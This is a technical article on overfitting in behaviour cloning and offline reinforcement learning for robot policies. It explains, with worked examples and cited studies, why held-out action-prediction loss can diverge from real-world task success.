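# Overfitting in behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning, and what held-out action-prediction loss reveals

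## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset

Behaviour cloning and offline reinforcement learning train a policy, meaning a program that chooses actions, from a fixed record of how someone or something acted. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning starts from a similar record with a score attached to each step, and looks for a policy that earns a high total score. In both methods, the policy does not act during training. Both can overfit, meaning that further training can fit the record more closely while predictions on unseen records from the same source get worse. The usual check is to keep part of the record out of training and measure how well the policy predicts the actions in that part. This check takes little compute, and researchers use it to decide when to stop training and which version of a policy to keep. Its usefulness for these decisions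 depends on how well it tracks what the policy does once it acts for itself.

The question matters in practice because behaviour cloning is now so widely used. The method goes back to the 1980s, and Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, describe it as the main basis of today's large-scale robot control.

### A robot arm and a hundred demonstrations

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) taught a low-cost robot arm to pick up a green felt ball and drop it in a basket, with two red balls on the table as distractors. One operator recorded 225 demonstrations by moving a second arm, whose motion the robot copied. Demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, or 514 steps at 30 steps per second. Cowling set 25 demonstrations aside and trained policies on subsets of the rest, including one of 100.

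At each step, the recording holds an *observation*, made up of two camera images and the positions of six joints (counting the gripper as one). Theoretical work more often uses the *state*, the full description of the situation, which includes the position of the ball even when the gripper hides it from both cameras. Much of the literature uses the two words interchangeably, and the difference matters only when something important is out of view. The *action* is the command sent to the arm, in this case a target position for each of the six joints. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives a probability to each action $a$ in a state $s$; the simplest policies output one action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, so one demonstration is one trajectory.

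Reinforcement learning adds a *reward*, a number for each step that measures how far the step serves the goal. Cowling's recordings contain no rewards, but it is easy to imagine some: 1 at the moment the ball lands in the basket, 0 at every other step. The *return* is the total reward over a trajectory. Capuano, Pascal and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Learning*, write it as

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

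where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the return of one attempt at the ball task is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the average return over many attempts is simply the success rate. Robot studies usually report the success rate for this reason.

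Each recorded step is a *tuple* $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$ of state, action, reward and next state. A hundred demonstrations of the ball task contain roughly 51,000 tuples, but these come from only a hundred separate attempts, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

### Behaviour cloning

The *behaviour policy*, written $\pi_\beta$, is whatever produced the recorded actions. It can be a person, a program or a mixture of several. In the ball task it is the operator, who might pass a red ball on the left one day and on the right the next. The dataset contains only samples of these habits.

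Behaviour cloning turns the imitation of $\pi_\beta$ into ordinary supervised learning: the observation is the input and the recorded action is the correct answer. With $N$ trajectories, the $i$-th of which has $T_i$ steps, training looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} L\big(a_t^{(i)}, \, \pi_\theta(o_t^{(i)})\big) .$$

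Here $o_t^{(i)}$ and $a_t^{(i)}$ are the observation and action at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $M$ is the total number of steps, and $L$ is the *loss*, a penalty for the mismatch between the policy's output and the recorded action. For joint positions, $L$ can be the absolute difference between the predicted and recorded positions. For a policy that outputs probabilities, it is usually $-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$, which is large when the policy assigns the recorded action a low probability.

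Training then repeats a small update, in which the program draws a random batch of steps from all the demonstrations, computes the average loss on the batch, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers it. One of Cowling's policies was ACT, a network that predicts a chunk of the next 100 actions at once. It went through 100,000 updates with eight steps in each batch, so with 100 demonstrations it was trained on each recorded step about 16 times. Diffusion Policy, which produces a chunk of actions by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages, used batches of 64 and was trained on each step about 125 times. This much repetition gives a large network ample opportunity to memorise the demonstrations.

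The cloning objective contains no reward, so a clumsy demonstration counts as much as a good one, and Capuano and colleagues note that cloning can at best match the demonstrator. The objective is also a sum over separate steps, so it doesn't include the effect of an error on what happens next. A one-degree error adds the same amount to the loss when the arm is swinging through empty air as when the gripper is closing on the ball.

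### Offline reinforcement learning

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define the offline problem as using a static set of tuples, collected by some behaviour policy, to find the policy that will earn the highest return when it is used, without any further interaction during learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead works by trial and error, with the policy acting, collecting the results and changing in response.

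The rewards let offline reinforcement learning aim to outperform the demonstrations instead of copying them. Suppose that in one demonstration the operator reaches the ball quickly but drops it, and in another reaches it slowly but grips it firmly. A clone would reproduce some blend of the two. An offline reinforcement learning method could in principle combine the quick approach with the firm grip and do better than either demonstration. Its data can therefore include mediocre or failed attempts, which would make a clone perform worse.

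Most of these methods train two networks. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic*, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the actor choose from then on. To train the critic, the program takes a tuple from the dataset and compares $Q(s_t, a_t)$ with

$$r_t + \gamma \, Q(s_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_{t+1}) ,$$

that is, the reward actually received plus the critic's own estimate for the next state, with $a'$ the action that the actor would pick there. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the gap. In the ball task the reward of 1 at the basket first raises the estimate for the last step, then for the step before it, and over many updates the credit spreads back to the start of the reach. Meanwhile the actor shifts towards actions with higher estimates.

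The weak point is $a'$, which may be an action that nobody took in any similar state. The critic's estimate is then a guess, and the actor moves towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. In trial-and-error learning, the policy would try the action and reveal the error. Offline methods have to guard against it in advance, either by keeping the actor close to the behaviour policy or by lowering the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions, as in conservative Q-learning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places the options on a continuum from exact copying of the behaviour policy to unrestrained reinforcement learning. The further a method is from exact copying, the less obvious it is that its policy *should* predict the recorded actions, because a policy that improves on the operator has to choose different actions from the operator in some states.

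### Held-out data and the two curves of overfitting

A low loss on the training data shows that the network fits those examples, but it could do this by memorising them. The standard remedy is to split the data into a *training set*, which the network learns from, and a *validation set*, also called held-out data, which is used only to evaluate the network and never to update its parameters.

Trajectory data has to be split by whole demonstrations. At 30 steps per second, consecutive frames are almost identical, so holding out individual frames at random would leave a near-copy of every test frame in the training set. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), a follow-up study of the same arm, used the 25 complete demonstrations set aside at the start, and its scoring program would not run if any of them appeared in a policy's training set.

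Nearly all introductory texts on neural networks print the same diagram, which Prechelt reproduces in *Early Stopping*. It plots average error per example against training time, with one curve for the training data and one for the validation data. Both curves start high and fall together while the network learns regularities common to all the data. For the arm, one such regularity is that the gripper closes once the ball is between the jaws. The training curve keeps falling, but the validation curve levels off, reaches a minimum and then rises, because the network has begun to rely on accidents of its training examples, such as where a red ball happened to lie in one demonstration. In this diagram, overfitting is the period after the minimum, when training error is falling and validation error is rising. A gap between the curves is not enough to diagnose overfitting, since nearly any network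 does somewhat better on examples it has trained on.

The diagram suggests a simple procedure, known as early stopping, which is to check the validation error periodically, stop when it is higher than at the previous check, and keep the network from that previous check. Prechelt shows that real curves can fall and rise repeatedly. One had 16 separate dips before severe overfitting set in at around the 400th pass through the data, and stopping at the first rise would have missed the best dip, at pass 205.

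A more forgiving approach is to save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, at regular intervals and choose among them later. Cowling saved ten checkpoints in each ACT and Diffusion Policy run, one every 10,000 updates.

There are two common ways to score a checkpoint on held-out trajectories. *Held-out loss* is the policy's training objective computed on data kept out of training. *Held-out action error* is the distance between the policy's output action and the recorded one. The two are nearly the same for ACT but differ for Diffusion Policy, because its training objective measures how well the network identifies noise added to a recorded action during training, while the policy produces an action only after many rounds of noise removal. Here, *held-out action-prediction loss* refers to either measure where the difference does not matter.

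### Predicting from recordings and acting in the world

Both scores are forms of *open-loop evaluation*. The policy receives a recorded observation and outputs an action, the program compares that action with the recorded one, and the next observation comes from the recording regardless of the policy's output. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy's commands move the arm, and the next camera images show the result. One such run is called a *rollout*. (Roboticists also use "open-loop" in a different sense, for a policy that carries out several actions before taking a new observation.) Cowling gave each trained policy ten rollouts from fixed ball positions, with 30 seconds to get the ball into the basket. The four ACT policies trained on 100 demonstrations differed only in the randomness of training, and together they succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts.

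*Covariate shift* is the difference between the states in the dataset and the states the policy reaches by its own actions. If a robot's gripper drifts to one side of every path the operator took, the cameras show a scene unlike any in the demonstrations. The policy's next prediction is then less reliable, and errors can compound.

Rollouts capture this and open-loop scores do not. The main drawback of rollouts is the time they take, because a person has to watch the robot, put the objects back after each attempt and record the outcome. Cowling's 1,340 rollouts were spread over 17 days. The follow-up study scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs on held-out demonstrations. Running ten rollouts for each checkpoint would have taken up to 97 hours, with up to 30 seconds per attempt and 20 for the reset. Scoring an ACT checkpoint on every held-out frame took about three minutes on one workstation.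 Ten rollouts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice, the two counts differed by two successes in ten on average.

A well-organised laboratory can run physical trials faster. *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with a standardised reset procedure, completed 180 physical trials of one policy in about 3.4 hours. But policies meant for many tasks need many more trials, and *AutoEval* (2025) estimates that a thorough test of a single checkpoint takes several days when a person runs it.

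Running a half-trained policy can also cause damage or harm. The policy can command speeds or joint positions that break the hardware, and in 48 of Cowling's rollouts the arm hit the basket, the table or a camera. With a cheap arm and felt balls, this is a nuisance. Levine and colleagues give medical treatment as the opposite extreme, where the histories of past patients could serve as a dataset but trying out a partly trained policy on a patient would be unacceptable. In such a setting, a metric computed offline may be the only evidence available before deployment.

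### Two questions

Held-out action-prediction loss measures how well a policy predicts unseen actions, at least for data from the same source as the training set. Only rollouts directly measure how well the policy does the task. Whether the loss is a good guide to task performance has to be established case by case.

Held-out action-prediction loss might not track how often a policy succeeds. Some deviations from the recorded action are harmless because the policy can correct them a moment later, while others make the task fail. *RACE* (2026), which proposes a replacement for average validation loss, points out that removing harmless deviations lowers the loss without adding any successes.

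Validation loss can get worse while a policy's success rate improves. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input, to move chess pieces with a robot arm. In simulation, with 100 demonstrations, validation loss reached its lowest point after about 2,000 updates and had more than doubled by the end of training. On the textbook diagram, this is severe overfitting, but the success rate rose from zero to 10% over the same run. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected a policy that never succeeded.

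## How training fits the dataset's noise, and what held-out loss measures

A robot arm can get better at moving chess pieces while its validation loss doubles, because for many current robot policies validation loss measures something other than the quality of the policy's actions. The explanation starts with noise in the recordings, which a large network fits if it trains for long enough.

### The part of an action that the policy cannot predict

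Suppose the operator of the ball-picking arm faced exactly the same camera images a hundred times. The hundred commands would differ. Hands tremble, the operator does not always pass a red ball on the same side, and a person at the table sees things that the cameras miss. For one joint, the recorded command is

$$a = f(s) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $f(s)$ is the behaviour policy's average command in state $s$ and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation from it, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. "Noise" here means $\varepsilon$, whatever its cause. The operator may have had an excellent reason for a deviation, but if nothing in the policy's input reveals the reason, the policy cannot predict it. A third camera might reveal it, and would then lower $\sigma^2$.

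Training on a dataset $D$ produces a policy $\hat f_D$. Another hundred demonstrations by the same operator would have produced a slightly different one. The expected squared error on a fresh action in state $s$, averaged over all the datasets the operator might have recorded, has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat f_D(s))^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise floor}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D[\hat f_D(s)]-f(s)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big[\hat f_D(s)\big]}_{\text{variance}} .$$

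The *noise floor* is the error that even a perfect model would make. *Bias* is the distance between the typical trained policy and the operator's average action. It is large when the network has not yet learned some regular pattern. *Variance* measures how much the policy's output depends on which demonstrations are in the dataset. The formula has no cross terms because the deviation in a fresh action is independent of everything in $D$. This independence fails for a tuple in the training set because the policy may already have fit that tuple's deviation.

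The network fits the noise gradually. Suppose it already outputs the ideal value $f(s_i)$ at step $i$ of the training data. Its loss there is $\varepsilon_i^2$, so the next update still pushes the output towards the recorded action $a_i$. Early in training these pushes do little damage, because the same parameters shape the output at thousands of steps, where the deviations point in different directions and their effects mostly cancel. The effects of patterns shared across steps do not cancel, so the network learns those patterns first. But a large network can also change its output near one recorded state while leaving it almost unchanged elsewhere, and then other steps do not cancel the push. With enough repetition, the output at $s_i$ moves from $f(s_i)$ to $a_i$. Held-out loss starts to rise once variance grows faster than bias shrinks.

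*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) analyses how long a network takes to fit noise in the extreme case where the training targets are pure noise. In a network with $m$ hidden units, the weights move substantially over a training time proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, but the training error hardly changes. The network becomes complex enough to fit the noise only after a time proportional to $m$.

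Laboratories normally can't observe variance, because they have one dataset and train their policy on all of it. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) split 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task into two separate training sets of 200 and an evaluation set of 600. They trained a diffusion policy on each training set, gave both policies the same held-out observations and the same starting noise, and measured the mean squared difference between their outputs. The difference shrank at first and then grew. For two independently drawn datasets, this quantity is twice the variance term, so the later increase shows variance rising. Each policy's outputs also moved closer to the actions in its own training set.

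### Memorising and averaging

A policy simple enough to analyse by hand shows the sizes involved. Let the operator's deviations be independent with standard deviation 0.1, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, and let the policy output the average of the $k$ recorded actions nearest to the current state. Assume for now that $f$ is the same at all $k$ of them. At a training state, the nearest recorded action is the very one the policy has to predict, so part of its deviation cancels:

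$$a_i - \hat f(s_i) = \Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\varepsilon_i - \frac1k\sum_{j\neq i}\varepsilon_j .$$

The variance of this expression is $\sigma^2(1-1/k)^2 + \sigma^2(k-1)/k^2$, which simplifies to $\sigma^2(1-1/k)$. The noise in a fresh action is independent of the average, so the variance of the average, $\sigma^2/k$, adds to the noise floor, $\sigma^2$, and the held-out error is $\sigma^2(1+1/k)$.

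| Actions averaged ($k$) | Training error | Held-out error | Squared distance from the operator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 | 0.0001 |

With $k=1$ the policy memorises the training data, so its training error is zero, but its held-out error is twice the noise floor. Ranking the four policies by training error gives the exact reverse of their ranking by held-out error.

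The table leaves out the bias that averaging over more actions can introduce. The nearest hundred recorded actions come from a wider range of states, where the operator's average action may be different. If it differs by 0.05, the squared bias adds 0.0025 and raises the held-out error for $k=100$ to 0.0126, which is worse than for $k=10$. Training a large network for a long time is a little like moving from the bottom row of the table to the top, although a network has no $k$.

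Even the policy in the top row may still work well. It outputs a command that the operator gave in nearly the same situation, so on average it deviates no further from the operator's average command than the operator did. If the operator's command would have worked, the copy probably will too. The policy's held-out error is double the floor only because it includes two independent deviations, one in the copied command and one in the held-out command.

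### What unseen tuples estimate

Once training has finished, the policy $\pi$ is a fixed function. Score it on $n$ tuples that played no part in training, and the average loss has the expected value

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell\big(a_j,\pi(s_j)\big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\beta,\; a\sim\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\ell(a,\pi(s))\big] ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one tuple and $d_\beta$ is the distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits. The held-out average is thus an unbiased estimate of the policy's prediction error on new recordings from the same source. Training tuples give an estimate that is too low. For squared error the expected shortfall, compared with fresh actions in the same states, is twice the covariance between the policy's output and the recorded action. In the table this covariance is $\sigma^2/k$, which gives the gap of 0.002 at $k=10$.

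The right-hand side depends only on the behaviour policy's states and actions, so covariate shift and reward don't affect it. It includes the noise floor, which is the same for every policy scored on the same data with the same squared-error measure, so a difference between two scores is easier to interpret than either score alone.

These results hold only if the held-out tuples had no influence on the policy, and it is easy to break this condition without noticing. Splitting the data by step instead of by trajectory breaks it because the noise in neighbouring frames is correlated. A hand that is slightly too high in one frame is still slightly too high a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose deviations in neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.95. If the neighbour of a held-out frame is in the training set, the memorising policy copies that neighbour's action and has an expected error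 of $2\sigma^2(1-0.95) = 0.001$. On a new demonstration its error would be 0.02. Splitting by step therefore understates the policy's error by a factor of twenty and puts it at a tenth of the noise floor.

Trajectories have to be held out whole, and sometimes in larger groups. Cowling recorded the demonstrations in nine batches under slightly different lighting and drew the 25 held-out ones from all nine, so the score estimates the error under lighting the policy has trained on. Estimating the error for new lighting or a new operator would require holding out every demonstration recorded in that lighting or by that operator.

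Treating the steps of a trajectory as independent leaves the average valid but makes it look far more precise than it is. The 25 held-out demonstrations contain 13,372 frames, about 535 each. If the errors of two frames in the same demonstration have a correlation of only 0.1, the variance of the average is $1 + 534 \times 0.1 \approx 54$ times what independent frames would give. The 13,372 frames then carry about as much information as 246 independent ones, and the true standard error is about seven times the naive one. Cowling avoids this by averaging within each demonstration and computing the standard error across the 25 averages.

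When the checkpoint with the lowest error on a validation set is selected, that error tends to underestimate the checkpoint's true error. Suppose a hundred checkpoints all have a true error of 0.011, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.0005. The lowest score will on average be about 0.0097, which is 2.5 standard errors below the true error and also below the noise floor. The effect is usually smaller in practice, because consecutive checkpoints scored on the same demonstrations share most of their measurement error. It is still worth keeping a third group of demonstrations, a *test set*, that nobody looks at until the choice is final.

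### The loss of each type of policy

Squared error is only one option, and the choice of loss determines what a rising held-out curve means.

A policy trained on squared error minimises its loss by outputting the mean recorded action for each observation, or the median if it is trained on absolute error. ACT trains on the absolute error of its chunk of actions, plus a regularising term used only in training. Its held-out loss is therefore an action error, in rescaled units.

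Other policies output a probability distribution. The simplest version gives a mean $\mu(o)$ and a standard deviation $s(o)$ for each joint, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action under a Gaussian:

$$L = \tfrac12\ln\big(2\pi s^2\big) + \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2s^2} .$$

The first term falls as $s$ shrinks, but the second grows quickly when $s$ is small compared with the actual error. A mixture of several Gaussians can put probability on separate actions and little on the actions between them. Policies that output such mixtures are still in use, although in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) a recurrent network with a Gaussian-mixture output succeeded less often than a diffusion policy in every condition of a simulated task.

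A Gaussian policy's held-out loss can rise even if its mean predictions stay the same. The memorising policy's held-out squared error of 0.02 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.14. If the policy's standard deviation is also 0.14, its average held-out loss is −0.55 nats (units of log-likelihood using the natural logarithm). The loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. If the standard deviation then shrinks to 0.05 while the means stay the same, the log-standard-deviation term falls by 1.03 and the squared-error term rises from 0.5 to 3.92. The loss therefore increases by about 2.4 nats, to 1.84, and the policy typically assigns a held-out action about a tenth of the density it did before.

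Training causes this overconfidence because the policy fits its standard deviation to its training errors, which shrink as it memorises the data. If the training errors also started at 0.14 and have fallen to 0.05, a stated standard deviation of 0.05 minimises the training loss, which is now about one nat lower. If the training errors reached zero, the loss would have no lower limit, so programmers often set a minimum for $s$. The smaller standard deviation doesn't change the arm's motion if the policy always executes its mean, and it reduces jitter if the policy samples its actions.

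Diffusion policies work without an explicit formula for the probability of an action. With $a$ a recorded chunk of actions, $z$ the added noise and $u$ its randomly chosen level, the corrupted chunk and the denoising loss are

$$x_u = \alpha_u a + \beta_u z, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z - z_\theta(x_u, o, u)\big\rVert^2 .$$

At the noisiest levels almost nothing of the action is left in $x_u$, and at the lowest levels it is nearly intact. Flow matching, which trains two of the other policies in Cowling's study, SmolVLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, mixes noise and action along a straight line, and the network predicts the direction from one to the other:

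$$x_u = (1-u)\,z + u\,a, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert (a - z) - v_\theta(x_u, o, u)\big\rVert^2 .$$

The policy then acts by starting from noise and following the predicted direction in small steps.

Both losses average over all levels of corruption, and neither includes the policy's final output. Their noise floor is also hard to determine. A slightly corrupted action is compatible with many combinations of action and noise, so even a perfect network cannot identify the noise exactly. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value*, point out that the lowest attainable loss is typically above zero and unknown, which makes it hard to tell a difficult dataset from an inadequate network. The loss also depends on the random draws of $z$ and $u$, so Cowling used the same four draws for every checkpoint to keep the comparison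 fair.

Held-out action error avoids these complications and also shows how the error is spread across the steps of a chunk. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) prefers it mainly because the denoising loss does not isolate each step's contribution. However, errors grow with distance into the future, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over 24, so the two policies' error levels are not directly comparable.

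### How a denoising network can memorise and still improve

A denoising network's held-out loss can rise while its actions get closer to the recorded ones. This can happen because, as Sun and colleagues note, the squared error in identifying the noise at a given corruption level equals the signal-to-noise ratio, $\alpha_u^2/\beta_u^2$, times the squared error in estimating the clean action. This ratio is very large at low corruption levels.

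This example compares three networks at a low corruption level, with $\alpha_u^2 = 0.99$ and $\beta_u^2 = 0.01$, so the multiplier is 99. All three receive the same observation, for which the operator's actions again have a standard deviation of 0.1. The first network is half-trained and produces actions with the right average but a standard deviation of 0.3. The second is perfect and reproduces the operator's spread. The third has memorised one recorded action for this observation and always returns that action.

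| Network | Held-out denoising loss at this level | Held-out squared action error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Perfect | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Memorising | 1.98 | 0.02 |

If training takes a policy from the first row to the last, its held-out denoising loss more than doubles while its action error falls by four fifths. The average squared distance between the memorised action and a fresh one is 0.02, which becomes a loss of 1.98 after applying the multiplier. At a lower corruption level, with $\beta_u^2 = 0.0001$, the memorising network's loss would be 200 and the perfect network's 0.99. Where action and noise have equal weight, the memorising network's loss is only 0.02. The average loss over all levels can therefore rise steeply because of the levels near the clean end alone. A real network can draw on many recorded actions and rarely memorises this completely, so its held-out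 loss rises less.

Measurements by Sun and colleagues are consistent with this. During training, the training loss fell at every noise level. The held-out loss rose only at lower noise levels, though this range extended higher for observations with few similar demonstrations. The held-out loss was also worse for a policy that received images than for a network trained on the same action chunks without observations. One explanation they suggest is that the image helps the network recognise individual training examples.

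Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the exact minimiser of the denoising loss on a finite training set reproduces the training examples, and that a network avoids this only because training stops early or its capacity is limited. They trained image-generating networks on between 128 and 32,768 small photographs of faces. Good images appeared after about 100,000 updates regardless of the size of the dataset. The time at which test loss began to rise and the time at which the network began to output copies both grew in proportion to the number of photographs, and the copies consistently came later. A rising held-out denoising loss can therefore be a sign of memorisation well before the network outputs copies.

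For robots, He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, argue that memorisation is how these policies succeed. They trained Diffusion Policy to grasp a cup from 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. Having only one demonstration per position ruled out the possibility that the policy was choosing among several recorded ways of grasping the same cup. They then placed the cup between the trained positions, moved it into an area without demonstrations and out of the camera's view, added unfamiliar objects, and even replaced one camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog. For each resulting motion they computed

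$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{distance to the closest training motion}}{\text{distance between the closest and second-closest training motions}} .$$

A perfect replay of a demonstration scores 1, and a motion halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5. The scores stayed close to 1, even with the pictures of animals. When the cup stood between four trained positions, the arm closely reproduced one of the four recorded motions instead of blending them. He and colleagues also built an explicit lookup table, which finds the most similar training observation and replays its stored actions. On the trained positions, the lookup table and Diffusion Policy both succeeded every time.

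The same study tested early stopping with a third of the data held out. Validation loss reached its minimum at around update 650, when the squared error of the policy's actions on the training data was still about 1,800 and had not converged. Early stopping would therefore have kept a policy that could not yet reproduce the motions it was trained on. The training error doesn't show that actions on unseen demonstrations kept improving, but Cowling's curves for the ball-picking arm do show this.

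The evidence for pure replay comes from small datasets. The score measures recall rather than quality, so a robot that perfectly replays the wrong demonstration scores 1. He and colleagues report success rates only for cup positions used in training. They expect more data to change the behaviour. In a toy problem, a network with 9.5 million parameters and 20 training points on the outline of a star generated only those points, but with 100,000 points it generated the whole outline. The behaviour also depends on the type of policy. *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a later version of the work, compared three policies trained on the same data. Diffusion Policy memorised, while ACT and GR00T, a large pretrained policy, interpolated between recorded actions.

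Replaying a recorded motion may help a robot in a way that no held-out score measures. Park and Levine suggest that a policy that closely follows the nearest demonstration also stays near the states in the dataset, where its predictions are reliable. They have not yet tested this quantitatively.

### Two valid routes

Action error has a weakness of its own, which shows up when there are two good ways to act. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead and the behaviour policy steers left ($a=-1$) or right ($a=+1$) equally often, with nothing in the observation to predict which. A policy that always outputs $c$ has an expected squared error of

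$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2 + \tfrac12(c+1)^2 = c^2 + 1 .$$

Held-out squared error is lowest at $c=0$, where it equals 1, but this policy drives into the obstacle. A policy that always goes right avoids the obstacle and has an error of 2. A policy that picks left or right at random, like the behaviour policy, also avoids the obstacle and has an error of 2, since it matches the recording half the time and is off by 2 the other half.

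All three policies have an absolute error of exactly 1, so absolute error cannot distinguish them. Under log-likelihood, a single Gaussian centred on the obstacle with a standard deviation of 1 has a loss of 1.42 nats. A mixture of two narrow Gaussians at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a loss of −0.69 nats, so the two-route policy correctly ranks ahead of the one that crashes. But a narrow Gaussian at +1 alone, which steers safely to the right every time, has a loss of almost 99 nats, because it gives almost no probability to the half of the recordings that go left. Likelihood measures how completely a policy covers the recorded behaviour, even though a driver needs only one of the two routes.

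*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) warns that using fewer denoising steps trivially reduces a diffusion policy's validation action error but does not improve its real-world performance. The two-route case suggests why. When a network starts from pure noise, its best single-step estimate of the clean action is the average of the recorded actions. One-step sampling would output 0, with an average error of 1, while the full procedure would output −1 or +1, with an average error of 2. Action errors are therefore only comparable between policies that use the same number of steps.

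How often real data looks like this is less clear. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a real example in city driving without a given route, where similar observations can precede a left or a right turn. A basic diffusion policy could express both decisions, but it also drove inconsistently. Such cases may be rarer in manipulation. The study of action chunking found that its trained diffusion policies mostly produced a single cluster of actions for a given observation, so scoring their average prediction caused no trouble in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2026) tested the popular explanation that diffusion and flow policies do well because they can represent several alternatives. It found that a simple two-step policy trained by regression essentially matched flow policies on common benchmarks. The paper concludes that fitting the full distribution of actions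 matters less than many researchers believe.

When several routes exist, one remedy is to draw $k$ actions from the policy for each held-out observation and score only the one closest to the recorded action. In the two-route case, choosing randomly between left and right then has an expected squared error of $4/2^k$, which is 2 for one draw and about 0.016 for eight. The policy that steers into the obstacle has an error of 1 for any number of draws. But the measure ignores the other draws, and a robot has to execute those as well. Sun and colleagues found that with large $k$ it favours checkpoints from very early in training, whose widely scattered actions include a few that are close to the expert's by chance. They therefore look at the whole range of errors across the draws. During training, the smallest errors reach their minimum early and then rise, while the largest keep shrinking.

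## What theory says about held-out loss and return

An action error on a recorded frame affects return only through what happens afterwards, so a theory that connects held-out loss to return has to account for the consequences of the policy's mistakes. The oldest results do this by assuming that every mistake lowers return as much as it could.

### Counting mistakes

Theoretical papers call the behaviour policy the *expert*, written $\pi^*$, whether or not it is skilled. Suppose for now that the expert is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state, and that actions come from a finite list, like the buttons on a game controller. Let $H$ (for horizon) be the number of steps and $R$ the range of the total reward. Let $L$ be the average probability, over the states the expert visits, that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ picks a different action from the expert. This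 is the simplest kind of held-out loss, measured by counting the mismatches in unseen demonstrations and dividing by the total number of steps in them.

Start the expert and the policy in the same state and give them the same luck, so that the same action has the same result in both runs. Until the first mismatch the two runs are identical, and the policy is still in a state that the expert visits. The probability that the first mismatch comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, the policy's error rate at that step on the expert's states. Without a mismatch the two returns are equal, and with one the policy loses at most $R$. Writing $J$ for the expected return,

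$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; R \cdot \Pr(\text{any mismatch}) \;\le\; R\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; R\,H\,L .$$

Anyone with held-out demonstrations from such an expert can compute this bound, but a useful guarantee requires a very small $L$. If the ball-picking arm were controlled by buttons, guaranteeing a success rate within ten percentage points of the operator's over 514 steps would require $L$ to be below $0.1/514$, or one mismatch in 5,140 steps. At that rate, Cowling's 25 held-out demonstrations would contain two or three mismatches, hardly enough to measure the rate.

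If every step can earn a reward between 0 and 1, then $R = H$ and the bound becomes $H^2L$. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived this quadratic dependence and attributed it to *compounding errors*. The policy's actions influence its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to states where it makes many more.

A simple copying task shows how mistakes can grow roughly quadratically with the number of steps. A program has to keep repeating one of two symbols. At each step it copies the previous symbol, with a 0.1% chance of writing the other one. In a held-out test it always reads the correct previous symbol, so it averages 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps. When it reads its own output, a wrong symbol persists until another slip reverses it, and the average is 4.7. Over 200 steps the held-out average doubles to 0.2, while the average on its own output nearly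 quadruples to 17.7. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes the formula behind these numbers from earlier work to show that the quadratic growth is real and not an artefact of the proof.

### One decisive step

A task might have 100 steps, only one of which affects the return. The right action at that step earns a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns nothing.

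Policy A errs at random on 5% of the harmless steps and is always right at the decisive one. Its error rate is $L = 99 \times 0.05/100 = 4.95\%$, and it always succeeds. Policy B is perfect on the harmless steps but errs half the time at the decisive one. Its error rate is 0.5%, but it succeeds only half the time.

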